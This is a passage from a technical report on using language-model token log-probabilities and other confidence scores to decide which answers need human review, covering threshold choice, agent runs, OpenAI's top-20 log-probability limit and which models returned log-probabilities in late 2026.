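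Temperature scaling is therefore enough when post-training has sharpened the option probabilities by about the same degree on all questions, and the questions at hand resemble those used to choose the temperature. Kadavath's three evaluations came close to meeting both conditions. Newer proposals try to improve on temperature scaling. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model as a guide, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) replaces the fitted temperature with a nested optimization for models that remain overconfident after DPO.

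If post-training has damaged the ranking of answers, temperature scaling can do little to repair it. The experiments on letter probabilities don't show how often this happens, because Zhu, He, Xiao and their colleagues all measured ECE and not AUROC. For stated confidence, Leng and colleagues found no consistent change in AUROC. For Llama3-8B, it rose after PPO in six of twelve cases and fell in the other six, by less than 0.05 each time.

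Zenn and Geiping found a more consistent link between likelihood and correctness in post-trained models than in base models. This is evidence about ranking, but its scope is narrow because the two kinds of model differed mostly on IFEval, which tests the kind of instruction-following about form that post-training teaches. On competition mathematics, both kinds had large positive correlations, so there is no sign that post-training destroyed the ranking there.

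Saturated decision tokens are a harder case, because rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when all their probabilities are indistinguishable from 1.

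## Using log-probabilities to decide which answers need checking

A score can be useful without separating every right answer from every wrong one. It may be enough to find a group of answers so reliable that nobody needs to check them. In selective automation, a program accepts each answer whose score s reaches a threshold τ and sends the rest to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = P(s ≥ τ)

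error rate among accepted answers = P(wrong | s ≥ τ)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and the threshold accepts 600 answers with an accuracy of 95%:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Sent for checking | 230 | 170 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 60%, and 30 errors get through. Accepting 600 answers at random would let through about 120 errors. The reviewers find an error in 42.5% of the answers they check, compared with 20% if they checked at random, but they also spend time on 230 correct answers.

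The best threshold depends on the cost of accepting a wrong answer, C_e, and the cost of a review, C_r. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) shows that if the score is calibrated, accepting answers that score above 1 − C_r/C_e and reviewing the rest gives the lowest expected cost. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.95.

Requiring each accepted answer to be at least 95% likely to be right is stricter than requiring 95% accuracy across the accepted answers as a group. The 600 accepted answers might consist of 500 that are each 98% likely to be right and 100 that are each only 80% likely. Together they are 95% accurate, but checking the second group would take 100 reviews and prevent about 20 errors, enough to justify 400 reviews at 20 reviews per error.

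### A test on reading comprehension

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several scores for deciding which answers need checking. Both work at Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study. They tested gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on 10,705 questions. Of these, 164 came from TruthfulQA and the rest from SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer. The model got 81% right.

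The model had to write its output as a JSON object, with a short answer in one field and a one-sentence explanation in the next. The token score, which was the length-normalized probability of the answer field alone, had an AUROC of 0.80. Averaging over the whole output lowered the AUROC to 0.64, because four fifths of the tokens were punctuation, field names and explanation.

In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, whole-response scores did better than answer-only scores. The order of writing probably explains the difference, because gemma gave its answer without reasoning first and explained it afterwards.

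### What a forced format does to the probabilities

Alves and Vermeersch used constrained decoding to guarantee valid JSON. At each position, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. If the model gives an opening brace a probability of 0.02 and an ordinary word a higher one, the brace still ends up with a probability of 1 and a log-probability of 0.

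The distortion matters most in fields with few permitted values. If a field allows only "approve" and "reject", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, rescaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. That looks like moderate confidence, although the model put 96% of its probability on other outputs. The distortion matters less in an open text field, but the format in this study also ruled out empty answers, so a model that would otherwise have left the field blank had to write something.

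Alves and Vermeersch therefore ran the prompt and finished output through the model again without the constraint, and used the token probabilities from this second pass instead of those from the constrained run. This requires an extra pass and access to either the model's weights or an interface that scores supplied text. It recovers the model's own probabilities, but for text that the constraint helped produce.

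### How many answers each score could accept

They compared the token score with several alternatives:

- The trained head is a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters that reads the model's final internal state. They fitted it on 74,873 graded answers.
- The text scorers learned from the same graded answers but see only the passage, question and answer, so they also work with closed models.
- Laya is a typed decision model, which returns probabilities for a list of options that the caller supplies. They used it without further training.
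- For the judge score, gemma graded its own answer in a separate call.
- For the self-score, gemma stated a probability of being right in a third JSON field.

They also applied all of these, without refitting, to 8,724 questions from six other question-answering datasets, where gemma got 65% right. These are the AUROCs and the percentages of answers each score could accept at a given target accuracy:

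| Score | AUROC | Accepted at 90% | Accepted at 95% | AUROC, other datasets | Accepted at 90%, other datasets | Accepted at 95%, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.88 | 85.5 | 62.1 | 0.83 | 39.1 | 20.7 |
| Text scorer (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1 | 22.7 | 0.74 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 71.8 | 15.4 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Laya | 0.74 | 57.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
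| Judge | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Self-score | 0.57 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the original datasets, the token score worked well at the 90% target but poorly at 95%. At 90%, reviewers could skip almost three quarters of the answers, and about 42% of the rest would be wrong. At 95%, they would still have to check 85% of the answers, and about 22% of those would be wrong, hardly more than the 19% they would find by checking at random.

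This weakness doesn't show up in AUROC, which measures the whole ranking, while a strict accuracy target depends only on the answers at the top. On the other datasets, the token score still had a respectable AUROC of 0.76, but so many of the highest-scoring answers were wrong that only 1.5% of answers could be accepted at 90% accuracy.

Recalibration wouldn't help here. Platt scaling lowered the token score's ECE from 0.11 to 0.01, but it didn't change the order of the answers, so the coverage available at each target stayed the same.

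The self-score had a raw ECE of 0.07, lower than the token score's, but it was useless for deciding which answers to accept. It took only eight distinct values over the 10,705 answers, which left few possible thresholds, and the accepted answers were less than 90% accurate at every one.

Asking for the self-score also changed the answers. On the other datasets, accuracy was 60.4% when the output included a self-score and 65.4% when it didn't. On the original datasets, the difference was only about one percentage point. The model wrote the score after the answer, so the effect presumably came from the prompt, which described the extra field.

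The scores may well rank differently for other models. Alves and Vermeersch acknowledge that a model with two billion parameters is poor at evaluating its own answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions whose answers are in a passage, and the results on the 164 TruthfulQA questions were too uncertain to rank the methods.

### Code that has to pass tests

Computer code is an attractive case for selective automation because tests can label answers as right or wrong. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros et al., 2024) compared token probabilities with test results for three older models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. In one task, the models filled in a missing line in functions from 50 open-source Python projects. Only 52% of completions with an average token probability above 0.9 passed the tests. That is better than the overall pass rate of about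 a third, but accepting all of these completions unchecked would still introduce an error nearly half the time.

Codex's probabilities for single tokens were well calibrated as forecasts of what the programmer had written. But matching the programmer's code is different from passing the tests. A typical-looking line can contain a bug, and about half of GPT-3.5's passing completions differed from the original line.

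For GPT-3.5, the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities and their product, the sequence likelihood, failed on different tasks. The skill score here is the fraction by which a score reduces the Brier score of a constant equal to the pass rate:

| Task | Pass rate | ECE, mean | ECE, product | Skill after Platt scaling, mean | Skill after Platt scaling, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
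| HumanEval functions | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| MBPP functions | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

For whole functions, the ECE of the product of the token probabilities almost equals the pass rate, as it would if nearly every program had a likelihood close to zero. After Platt scaling, the product was still the more informative of the two scores. Program length doesn't explain this, because length alone had no predictive skill on HumanEval, though that result is uncertain with only 164 problems.

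Rescaling helped very little on bug fixing, where no skill score was above 0.05. For line completion, the best result was a skill score of 0.15 after rescaling, from a version of P(True) whose prompt included five similar completions and their test results.

Spiess and colleagues also warn of "bucket collapse", in which Platt scaling moves every value of an uninformative score to the overall pass rate. The score then has an ECE near zero, like the constant 0.7 for the ten answers, but it can't be used to choose which answers to check, because any threshold accepts either all of them or none.

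### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. One run may contain thousands of tokens, most of them routine, and there is no obvious way to combine their probabilities into one score.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. For one of their three models, GPT-OSS-120B, they pooled and averaged the token log-probabilities from all the runs in each domain. The mean was about −0.20 for tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, and about −0.27 for harder tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. These correspond to geometric mean token probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.76.

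Agents also succeeded more reliably on the procedural tasks, so the averages tracked success across task types. But Ríos-García and colleagues didn't test whether successful runs had higher log-probabilities than failed runs in the same domain, as they would need to for a threshold to work. The gap between task types could also come from the text itself, since a routine script is probably more predictable than a discussion of spectra.

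*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested single runs of three open-weight coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked on command-line, database and Python tasks, with up to ten turns each. Token probability averaged over the run had a mean AUROC of 0.55 across the nine combinations of model and task, with a range of 0.45 to 0.70. DeepSeek-Coder's results on the Python tasks look like bucket collapse, because the recalibrated score had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52.

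*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses token log-probabilities from every step of a run, not just the last, to describe how confidence changes. These features did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.70. A classifier that used the model's internal state at each action averaged 0.76.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibration at each step doesn't imply calibration over the whole run. If the agent can't repair mistakes, a run succeeds only when every step does. Twenty independent steps with a 98% chance of success each would all succeed only 67% of the time, while the average step probability would still be 0.98. Real agents can often repair mistakes, so multiplying the step probabilities may be too pessimistic.

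Larger models can assess their own runs more accurately than gemma assessed its answers. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters on long web-research tasks and difficult exam questions. The models' stated confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for perplexity at the same step. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark.

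Halfway through a run, none of the signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60. Early confidence often referred to a line of search that the agent later abandoned for another. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions are harder to undo, stated confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78.

Even an AUROC of 0.85 doesn't guarantee a low error rate among accepted runs. With a threshold of 0.9 on final stated confidence, the system flagged 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. But 62% of all runs failed, so these averages imply that about a third of the runs it accepted had also failed.

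### Choosing a threshold and keeping it valid

None of these scores comes with a threshold, so someone has to choose one using answers of known correctness from the same task. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) follows this approach for agents, using the mean log-probability as an input to a function fitted on validation runs rather than as a probability of success.

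Brom found that the obvious method, taking the lowest threshold at which the labelled answers reach the target accuracy, often fails. In 147 of 190 tests on typed decision models, thresholds chosen this way missed their target on new data too often to count as reliable. The measured accuracy only just reaches the target at the chosen threshold, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. This reasoning doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it should apply to token probabilities too. For one of Alves and Vermeersch's text scorers, a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy gave 94.2% on answers that weren't used to choose it.

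A safer rule requires evidence that the true accuracy is above the target. Brom tested one version that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely, updates on the labelled answers, and accepts a threshold only if the probability that accuracy exceeds the target is then at least 95%. For a target of 95%, this takes at least 58 accepted answers with no errors, or 92 with one error. For a target of 99%, it takes 298 with no errors. These counts include only answers above the threshold, so at the token score's coverage of 15.4%, collecting 58 would mean labelling about 380 answers.

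The labelled answers must also resemble those the system will handle later. Brom set one model's threshold on English text, and the model then met the 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other locales. Ordinary typing errors could also make a model miss a target it had met on clean text. In the study by Alves and Vermeersch, a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the trained head gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers on the original datasets and 88% on other datasets.

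A new model version needs a new threshold, even if its answers look much the same, because post-training can shift all the probabilities and a recalibration fitted to one model can fail badly on another. Changes to the prompt, output format or sampling temperature are also reasons to recheck the threshold, since one extra JSON field lowered gemma's accuracy by five percentage points. When conditions changed gradually and performance declined, Brom found that retesting the threshold in each period satisfied the guarantee more often than the alternatives he tried.

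Reviewers who check only the answers below a threshold can't tell when it has stopped working, because they don't see the errors above it. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a fraction of the answers above the threshold. A random sample of 200 of these answers would usually be enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one, since it would contain about 10 errors at the lower rate and 20 at the higher.

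## What OpenAI's top-20 limit removes

Setting a threshold on token probabilities requires an interface that returns them, and OpenAI's returns only some. According to OpenAI's reference page for chat completions, a developer can request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and may receive fewer. (The maximum was 5 in December 2023, when OpenAI published its tutorial.) The response also includes the log-probability of the token the model wrote if that token is among the 20 most likely. Otherwise the value is −9999.0, a fixed code, or sentinel, meaning that the token was very unlikely.

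The 20 most likely tokens are 0.01% of a vocabulary of 200,000, but they usually have nearly all of the probability. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports a share of 95% to 99.7% for twelve language models. How much the missing probability matters depends on the signal.

### Sequence likelihood and the value −9999

In a March 2025 case from the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a model writing a poem followed "Whispers of forgotten dreams" with "are", and the API returned a log-probability of −9999 for that word. The 20 listed alternatives ranged from "softly" at −1.52 (21.9%) to "echo" at −5.77 (0.3%).

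Taken literally, −9999 is a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a log-probability of −0.1 and one has the sentinel. Its length-normalized probability then depends on what one does with that token:

| Value used for the token | Mean log-probability | Length-normalized probability |
|---|---|---|
| −9999, as returned | −100.09 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| None (token deleted) | −0.100 | 0.905 |
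| −5.77, the 20th log-probability | −0.157 | 0.855 |
| −8, if that were the true value | −0.179 | 0.836 |
| −12, if that were the true value | −0.219 | 0.803 |

Leaving the sentinel in makes the score measure little except the share of tokens that have it. An answer with a single sentinel ranks below almost any answer without one, even one made up of unlikely tokens. Deleting the token instead makes the score too high, because it removes the least likely token in the answer. The answer then looks more confident than if that token had been unlikely but still in the top 20.

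A better method is to use the 20th log-probability as an upper bound. A token outside the list can't be more likely than the last token on it, so "are" had a log-probability of at most −5.77. If the developer asked for only five alternatives, the fifth log-probability is a valid but looser bound.

The bound overstates confidence, which is risky when a program decides which answers nobody will check. Recomputing the score with a much lower log-probability, such as −12, shows whether the decision changes. In this example, length-normalized probability falls modestly, from 0.855 to 0.803, while sequence likelihood falls by a factor of about 500. The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities hardly changes, because replacing a probability of 0 with 0.003 moves the average of 100 tokens by 0.00003.

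Developers could once look up the exact value with the logit bias, an option that adds a chosen number b to a token's logit. A large enough bias brought any token into the list, and its original probability p followed from the biased probability p′:

p = p′ / (p′ + (1 − p′) · exp(b))

For example, if a bias of 10 raised a token's probability to 0.5, its original probability was about 0.000045. This method no longer works because OpenAI now returns log-probabilities from before the bias is applied.

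Sentinels are most common with plain sampling at temperature 1, where the chance of drawing a token from outside the list equals the total probability of the unlisted tokens. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, puts this at 1.15% for GPT-4o mini, or about one sentinel per 100 tokens. Lower temperatures make sentinels rarer, and a program that always takes the top token should never produce one. In the forum thread, one developer also reported sentinels on brackets and colons in JSON output, with an empty list of alternatives. That was apparently a temporary fault, but an empty list has no 20th log-probability to use as a bound.

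### Tail mass and the missing entropy

The total probability of the unlisted tokens is called the tail mass. If the list has k tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_k, the tail mass is

m = 1 − (p₁ + … + p_k)

Rounding can make the listed probabilities add up to slightly more than 1, in which case m should be set to 0.

Entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary. One can calculate the listed tokens' contribution exactly but can only bound the contribution of the unlisted tokens. Let q be the smallest listed probability and V the vocabulary size.

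For the lower bound, note that no unlisted token can have a probability above q, or above m. Each therefore has a negative log-probability of at least ln(1 / min(m, q)). Averaged over a total probability of m, the unlisted part is at least

m · ln(1 / min(m, q))

The upper bound comes from spreading the tail mass evenly over all V − k unlisted tokens, which gives the highest entropy possible. Each token then has a probability of m / (V − k), and the unlisted part is

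m · ln((V − k) / m)

With m = 0.02, q = 0.0005, k = 20 and V = 200,000, the lower bound is 0.02 · ln(2,000) = 0.15 nats and the upper bound is 0.02 · ln(9,999,000) = 0.32 nats. The vocabulary size can be approximate, since doubling V would raise the upper bound by only 0.014 nats.

At the word "are" in the poem, the 20 listed tokens had 94.5% of the probability and contributed 2.17 nats to the entropy. The unlisted tokens had the other 5.5% and added between 0.32 and 0.83 nats, so the full entropy was between 2.48 and 3.00 nats.

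Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, use a smaller upper bound. They sample only from the 50 most likely tokens, so they spread the tail mass over the 50 − k of these that the list omits. But as they explain, OpenAI's interface and the open-source program vLLM typically return log-probabilities computed before any adjustment for sampling, which also give some probability to tokens beyond the 50th. In the example with m = 0.02, their formula gives 0.146 nats, less than the lower bound of 0.152, because thirty tokens with at most 0.0005 each can hold only 0.015 of the missing 0.02.

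### Why renormalizing hides uncertainty

A common shortcut is to divide the listed probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy of the result. This treats the unlisted tokens as impossible. Four invented distributions show the effect for a list of 20:

| Distribution | Tail mass | True entropy | Listed part only | Renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.99, 100 at 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
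| 20 equally likely tokens | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 equally likely tokens | 0.80 | 4.61 | 0.92 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 equally likely tokens | 0.98 | 6.91 | 0.14 | 3.00 |

Renormalized entropy can't exceed ln 20, or 3.00 nats, however many tokens the model is choosing among. The error is therefore largest when the distribution is flat and the model is most uncertain. Using the listed part without renormalizing is even less accurate in the last two rows, because it falls toward zero as the distribution gets flatter. A program that relied on it would rank the most uncertain position in the table among the most certain. Adding the lower bound for the tail avoids both problems and gives the exact entropy in the last two rows.

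Such flat distributions are rare in real text. Moslonka and colleagues found that, across 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the median tail mass was below 0.01% even with a list of only ten. But a minority of positions have much more. In Sneiderman's 140 open-ended completions, about one token in five had a tail mass above 1% with a list of 20.

These positions have little effect on a long response's average entropy, at least compared with the differences between responses. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) compares full entropy with the part contributed by the ten most likely tokens, over the last 2,048 tokens of each response. The two measures ranked responses almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9999 on mathematics, reasoning and code. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information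 Conveyance* (2026) reports that extending its renormalized lists from 100 to 5,000 tokens didn't change its conclusions about how a response's entropy relates to its length.

*Entropy Sentinel* directly tests how a top-20 limit affects predictions of correctness. For Phi-3.5-Mini on three sets of mathematics and science problems, using the full vocabulary instead of the top 20 tokens changed the AUROC of mean entropy by at most 0.002. The AUROC of maximum entropy rose by 0.007 on one set and fell by 0.007 on another. The largest changes, of up to 0.032, were in statistics about the shape of the entropy distribution, which predicted correctness better when computed from the top 20.

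Self-certainty is a different matter, because a list of 20 leaves out 99.99% of the terms it averages. DeepConf's token confidence loses nothing.

### Labels that are missing or split

P(True) and multiple-choice confidence need the probabilities of particular labels, and one of these labels may be missing from the top 20. Suppose A, which stands for "True", has a log-probability of −0.00002, the 20th token has −16.6, and B is missing. B's probability is then at most 0.00000006, so P(True) is known almost exactly, to between 0.99999994 and 1.

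The limit removes the ranking among answers whose top-20 lists omit B. If B's true log-probability is −18 for one answer and −25 for another, the second answer has much higher log-odds. When B's missing probability is counted as zero, both answers get a P(True) of exactly 1. Substituting the 20th log-probability for B's breaks the tie, but it ranks the answers by the probability of an unrelated token.

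That ranking can be valuable even when nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open-weight models judge their own solutions to mathematics problems with YES or NO. They computed P(YES) in the same way as P(True) and compared it with the single word that the model produced:

| Model | Dataset | P(YES) within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | AUROC, word only | AUROC, P(YES) |
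|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 96% | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 96% | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 75% | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 95% | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 89% | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 68% | 0.522 | 0.696 |

For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, almost every score was close to 0 or 1, yet P(YES) ranked the answers far better than the output word alone did. Much of the information must therefore lie in differences between scores that look the same when rounded, and someone without log-probabilities would lose it.

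When Gulati and Wunder recomputed P(YES) from only the top 20 tokens, AUROC changed by at most 0.00009. In four of the six cases, the top 20 always included at least one of YES and NO. In the worst of the six, both were missing for 7 of 4,883 answers, which then got a score of 0.5. YES and NO are the natural replies to the question, so they are nearly always among the 20 most likely tokens, even when one of them is very unlikely.

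Rounding can produce ties as well. In the forum thread, one token has a log-probability of 0.000000 while the next has −23.375. If P(True) is calculated from such values and stored to a few decimals, many answers will have a P(True) of 1. Subtracting the log-probabilities of the two labels gives the log-odds, which preserves differences between these answers. The log-odds are still somewhat coarse, because neighbouring log-probabilities in the thread's lists differ by multiples of 0.125.

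A label's probability can also be split across several spellings, because "True", "true" and "True" with a space in front are different tokens. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.60, "true" 0.30 and "False" 0.05, while "false" is missing from a top-20 list whose lowest probability is 0.0005. Using only the capitalized forms, P(True) is 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.923. Adding up the listed spellings gives 0.90 / 0.95, or 0.947. The result is still 0.947 if the missing "false" is given its maximum possible probability of 0.0005, so the top-20 limit changes this estimate less than ignoring the lowercase spellings does.

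Matching spellings too loosely is also a mistake. Gulati and Wunder found that a search for words starting with "no" would count 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary as NO, including "not" and "November". In their data, using this search instead of exact matching changed AUROC by at most 0.0011, presumably because the extra tokens had very little probability in that position.

Answer letters are missing from the list more often when a question has more options. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used lists of 200 tokens, ten times OpenAI's limit, and still found all the answer letters for only 84.0% of questions on ARC-Challenge and 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The missing letters had negligible probability.

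*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of the top-20 limit on five OpenAI models, which rated statements with one of six digits. When digits were missing from the top 20, the researchers filled them in two ways, with the smallest listed log-probability and with practically zero probability. The choice made the largest difference for GPT-4.1 Nano, but even there the study's two summary measures changed by less than 0.004 and 0.00004. These small changes suggest that missing labels seldom matter for averages, although the measures describe how ratings vary, not whether answers are correct.

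### Prediction quality and the length of the list

Few experiments vary the length of the list and measure how well the resulting score predicts errors. These experiments use open-weight models because outsiders can't see the full distribution of OpenAI's models to compare it with the top 20.

For multiple-choice questions, a short list of log-probabilities is enough to measure expected calibration error (ECE). Sneiderman ran four models on his own hardware with about 99,000 log-probabilities per position, then cut the lists to various lengths. ECE was the same with 5 tokens as with all of them. This is only weak evidence about ranking, because scores of 0.9999 and 0.99999999 are interchangeable for ECE but rank differently.

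Shapiro and colleagues tested longer text. Their detector, HALT, is a small neural network that reads the log-probabilities of a response in order and predicts whether the response contains a false or unsupported statement or a reasoning error. They trained it on lists of different lengths from Llama 3.1 8B and measured F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are really wrong with the share of wrong responses that get flagged. They computed it for both classes, right and wrong, and took the average:

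| Log-probabilities per token | F1, all responses | F1, average of ten task groups | Probability covered, twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.546 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.556 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 0.658 | 0.604 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 0.661 | 0.612 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 0.670 | 0.630 | 95–99.7% |

Most of the improvement on all responses came from the first ten log-probabilities. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that performance levels off near 20, but they tried no list longer than 20, and performance improved more from 15 to 20 than from 10 to 15. These last gains were small and could also be due to chance, since the margins of error for single task groups were at least 0.04.

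Moslonka and colleagues fitted a weight to the entropy contribution of each rank in the list, so that more and less likely tokens could count differently. For Falcon-3-10B on TriviaQA, AUROC stopped improving earlier, when the list had about eight to ten tokens.

The way log-probabilities are combined seems to matter more than their number. In the HALT experiments, detectors given only summary statistics of the top-20 lists reached an F1 of at most 0.430, compared with 0.593 for the network given one log-probability per token in order. Sneiderman compared five ways of combining token probabilities, including the product, two kinds of mean and the minimum, and the choice changed a model's ECE by 0.15 to 0.29.

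The names of the listed tokens are another source of information, and one that most scores ignore. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, trained a detector called LOS-Net on the sorted probabilities and the rank of the chosen token, without the words themselves. Such a detector can't distinguish a model that hesitates between "big" and "huge" from one that hesitates between "big" and "small". Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, added a code for each token's text and tested both versions on GPT-4.1, with ten candidates per position:

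| Questions | AUROC, probabilities only | AUROC, with token names |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, without the source articles | 0.642 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| Natural Questions, with a passage | 0.655 | 0.736 |
| Average | 0.674 | 0.718 |

The average gain of 0.045 is far larger than any difference in AUROC between a top-20 list and the full vocabulary in the tests of mean entropy and P(YES). Some of this gain may have little to do with the model's uncertainty, because the words also indicate what a question is about, and a detector trained on labelled answers can learn which subjects the model gets wrong.

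### Text the model did not write

OpenAI's interface has a second restriction that a longer list would not remove. It returns log-probabilities only for tokens in the content of the reply, so users can't get them for text they supply or for a reasoning model's hidden reasoning.

OpenAI's top-20 limit rules out several methods that work with open-weight models. Users can't compare the likelihoods of the written-out options in a multiple-choice question, or of the same statement labelled "true" and "false", as Srey and colleagues did. They also can't run a finished JSON answer through the model again without the format constraint, as Alves and Vermeersch did to recover undistorted probabilities. HALT's main experiments would also be impossible, because HALT scored existing responses, most of which came from other models.

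In principle, a developer could score a supplied text one token at a time, by sending the text before each token and looking for that token among the 20 alternatives. This takes a separate request for every token, and some tokens won't be on the list. In the HALT data, 2.07% of the tokens in supplied responses were outside the top 19, which is about four tokens in a 200-token answer.

Chat models may also start a new reply instead of continuing the text. In one example from the forum thread, GPT-4o mini gave "favorite" a log-probability of −10.9 after the words "My least", which is a probability of about 0.002%. Nearly all the probability went to "My", apparently because the model was about to start the sentence again. The low number measures the model's tendency to begin a new reply, so it can't be used to judge whether "favorite" is a likely next word.

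P(True) avoids the restriction because the prompt contains the answer and the model generates only the label. It can therefore score an answer from a person or another model, which sequence likelihood can't do through this interface.

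## Which models return log-probabilities in late 2026

OpenAI's top-20 limit matters only for models that return log-probabilities. By late 2026, several of the most capable models no longer returned them, and for others, availability depended on whether the model reasoned before replying.

### OpenAI

The GPT-6 models can write hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers control how much with a setting called reasoning effort. Its lowest value is "none", which only some of the models offer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all log-probability parameters from a request unless effort is "none", so a model that doesn't offer "none" never returns log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms this for GPT-6 Astra in the entry for its release.

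| Model | Release in 2026 | Effort "none" | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | No | Never |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | Yes | Only at "none" |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Yes | Only at "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | No | Never |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | Yes | Only at "none" |

Users who upgrade from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out a week later, therefore lose log-probabilities. As of late November, the guide did not cover GPT-6.2, so it doesn't show whether that version returns them.

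Support is less consistent among the GPT-5 models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes the error that the first GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another user got log-probabilities for the chosen tokens from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. When the request also asked for two or more alternatives per token, only GPT-5.1 returned them, and the other three models gave a server error. According to the thread, GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

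If an API returns log-probabilities only for the chosen tokens, a developer can compute sequence likelihood and length-normalized probability but not token entropy. The developer also cannot compute P(True) exactly. If the model picks the label for "True" with a probability of 0.77, the label for "False" could have any probability from 0 to 0.23, so P(True), which is normalized over the two labels, lies between 0.77 and 1.

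OpenAI is retiring older models that return log-probabilities. Its reference page gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both, according to its current list of retirements. GPT-6 Luna can still return log-probabilities if the developer sets effort to "none". Anyone using a threshold fitted to GPT-4o will need to fit a new one to the model that replaces it.

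An earlier version of that list, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, gave September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for the base models davinci-002 and babbage-002. The GPT-6 guide offers no replacement base model, so it gives outsiders no way to repeat the GPT-4 plots' before-and-after comparison on a current OpenAI model.

### Google

Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI models, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) shows developers how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It recommends using the log-probabilities to decide which outputs to accept automatically. For example, a developer could accept a classification only if its probability exceeds 90%, or send it to a person when the top two labels have similar probabilities.

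In his example, the model has to classify the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214 (97.9%), "Positive" −4.8219 (0.8%) and "Negative" −5.6293 (0.4%). These add up to 99.0%, although the request allowed only these three labels. If the numbers are real output and not an illustration, Google calculated the probabilities before applying the format constraint, which avoids the distortion that Alves and Vermeersch had to undo with a second pass.

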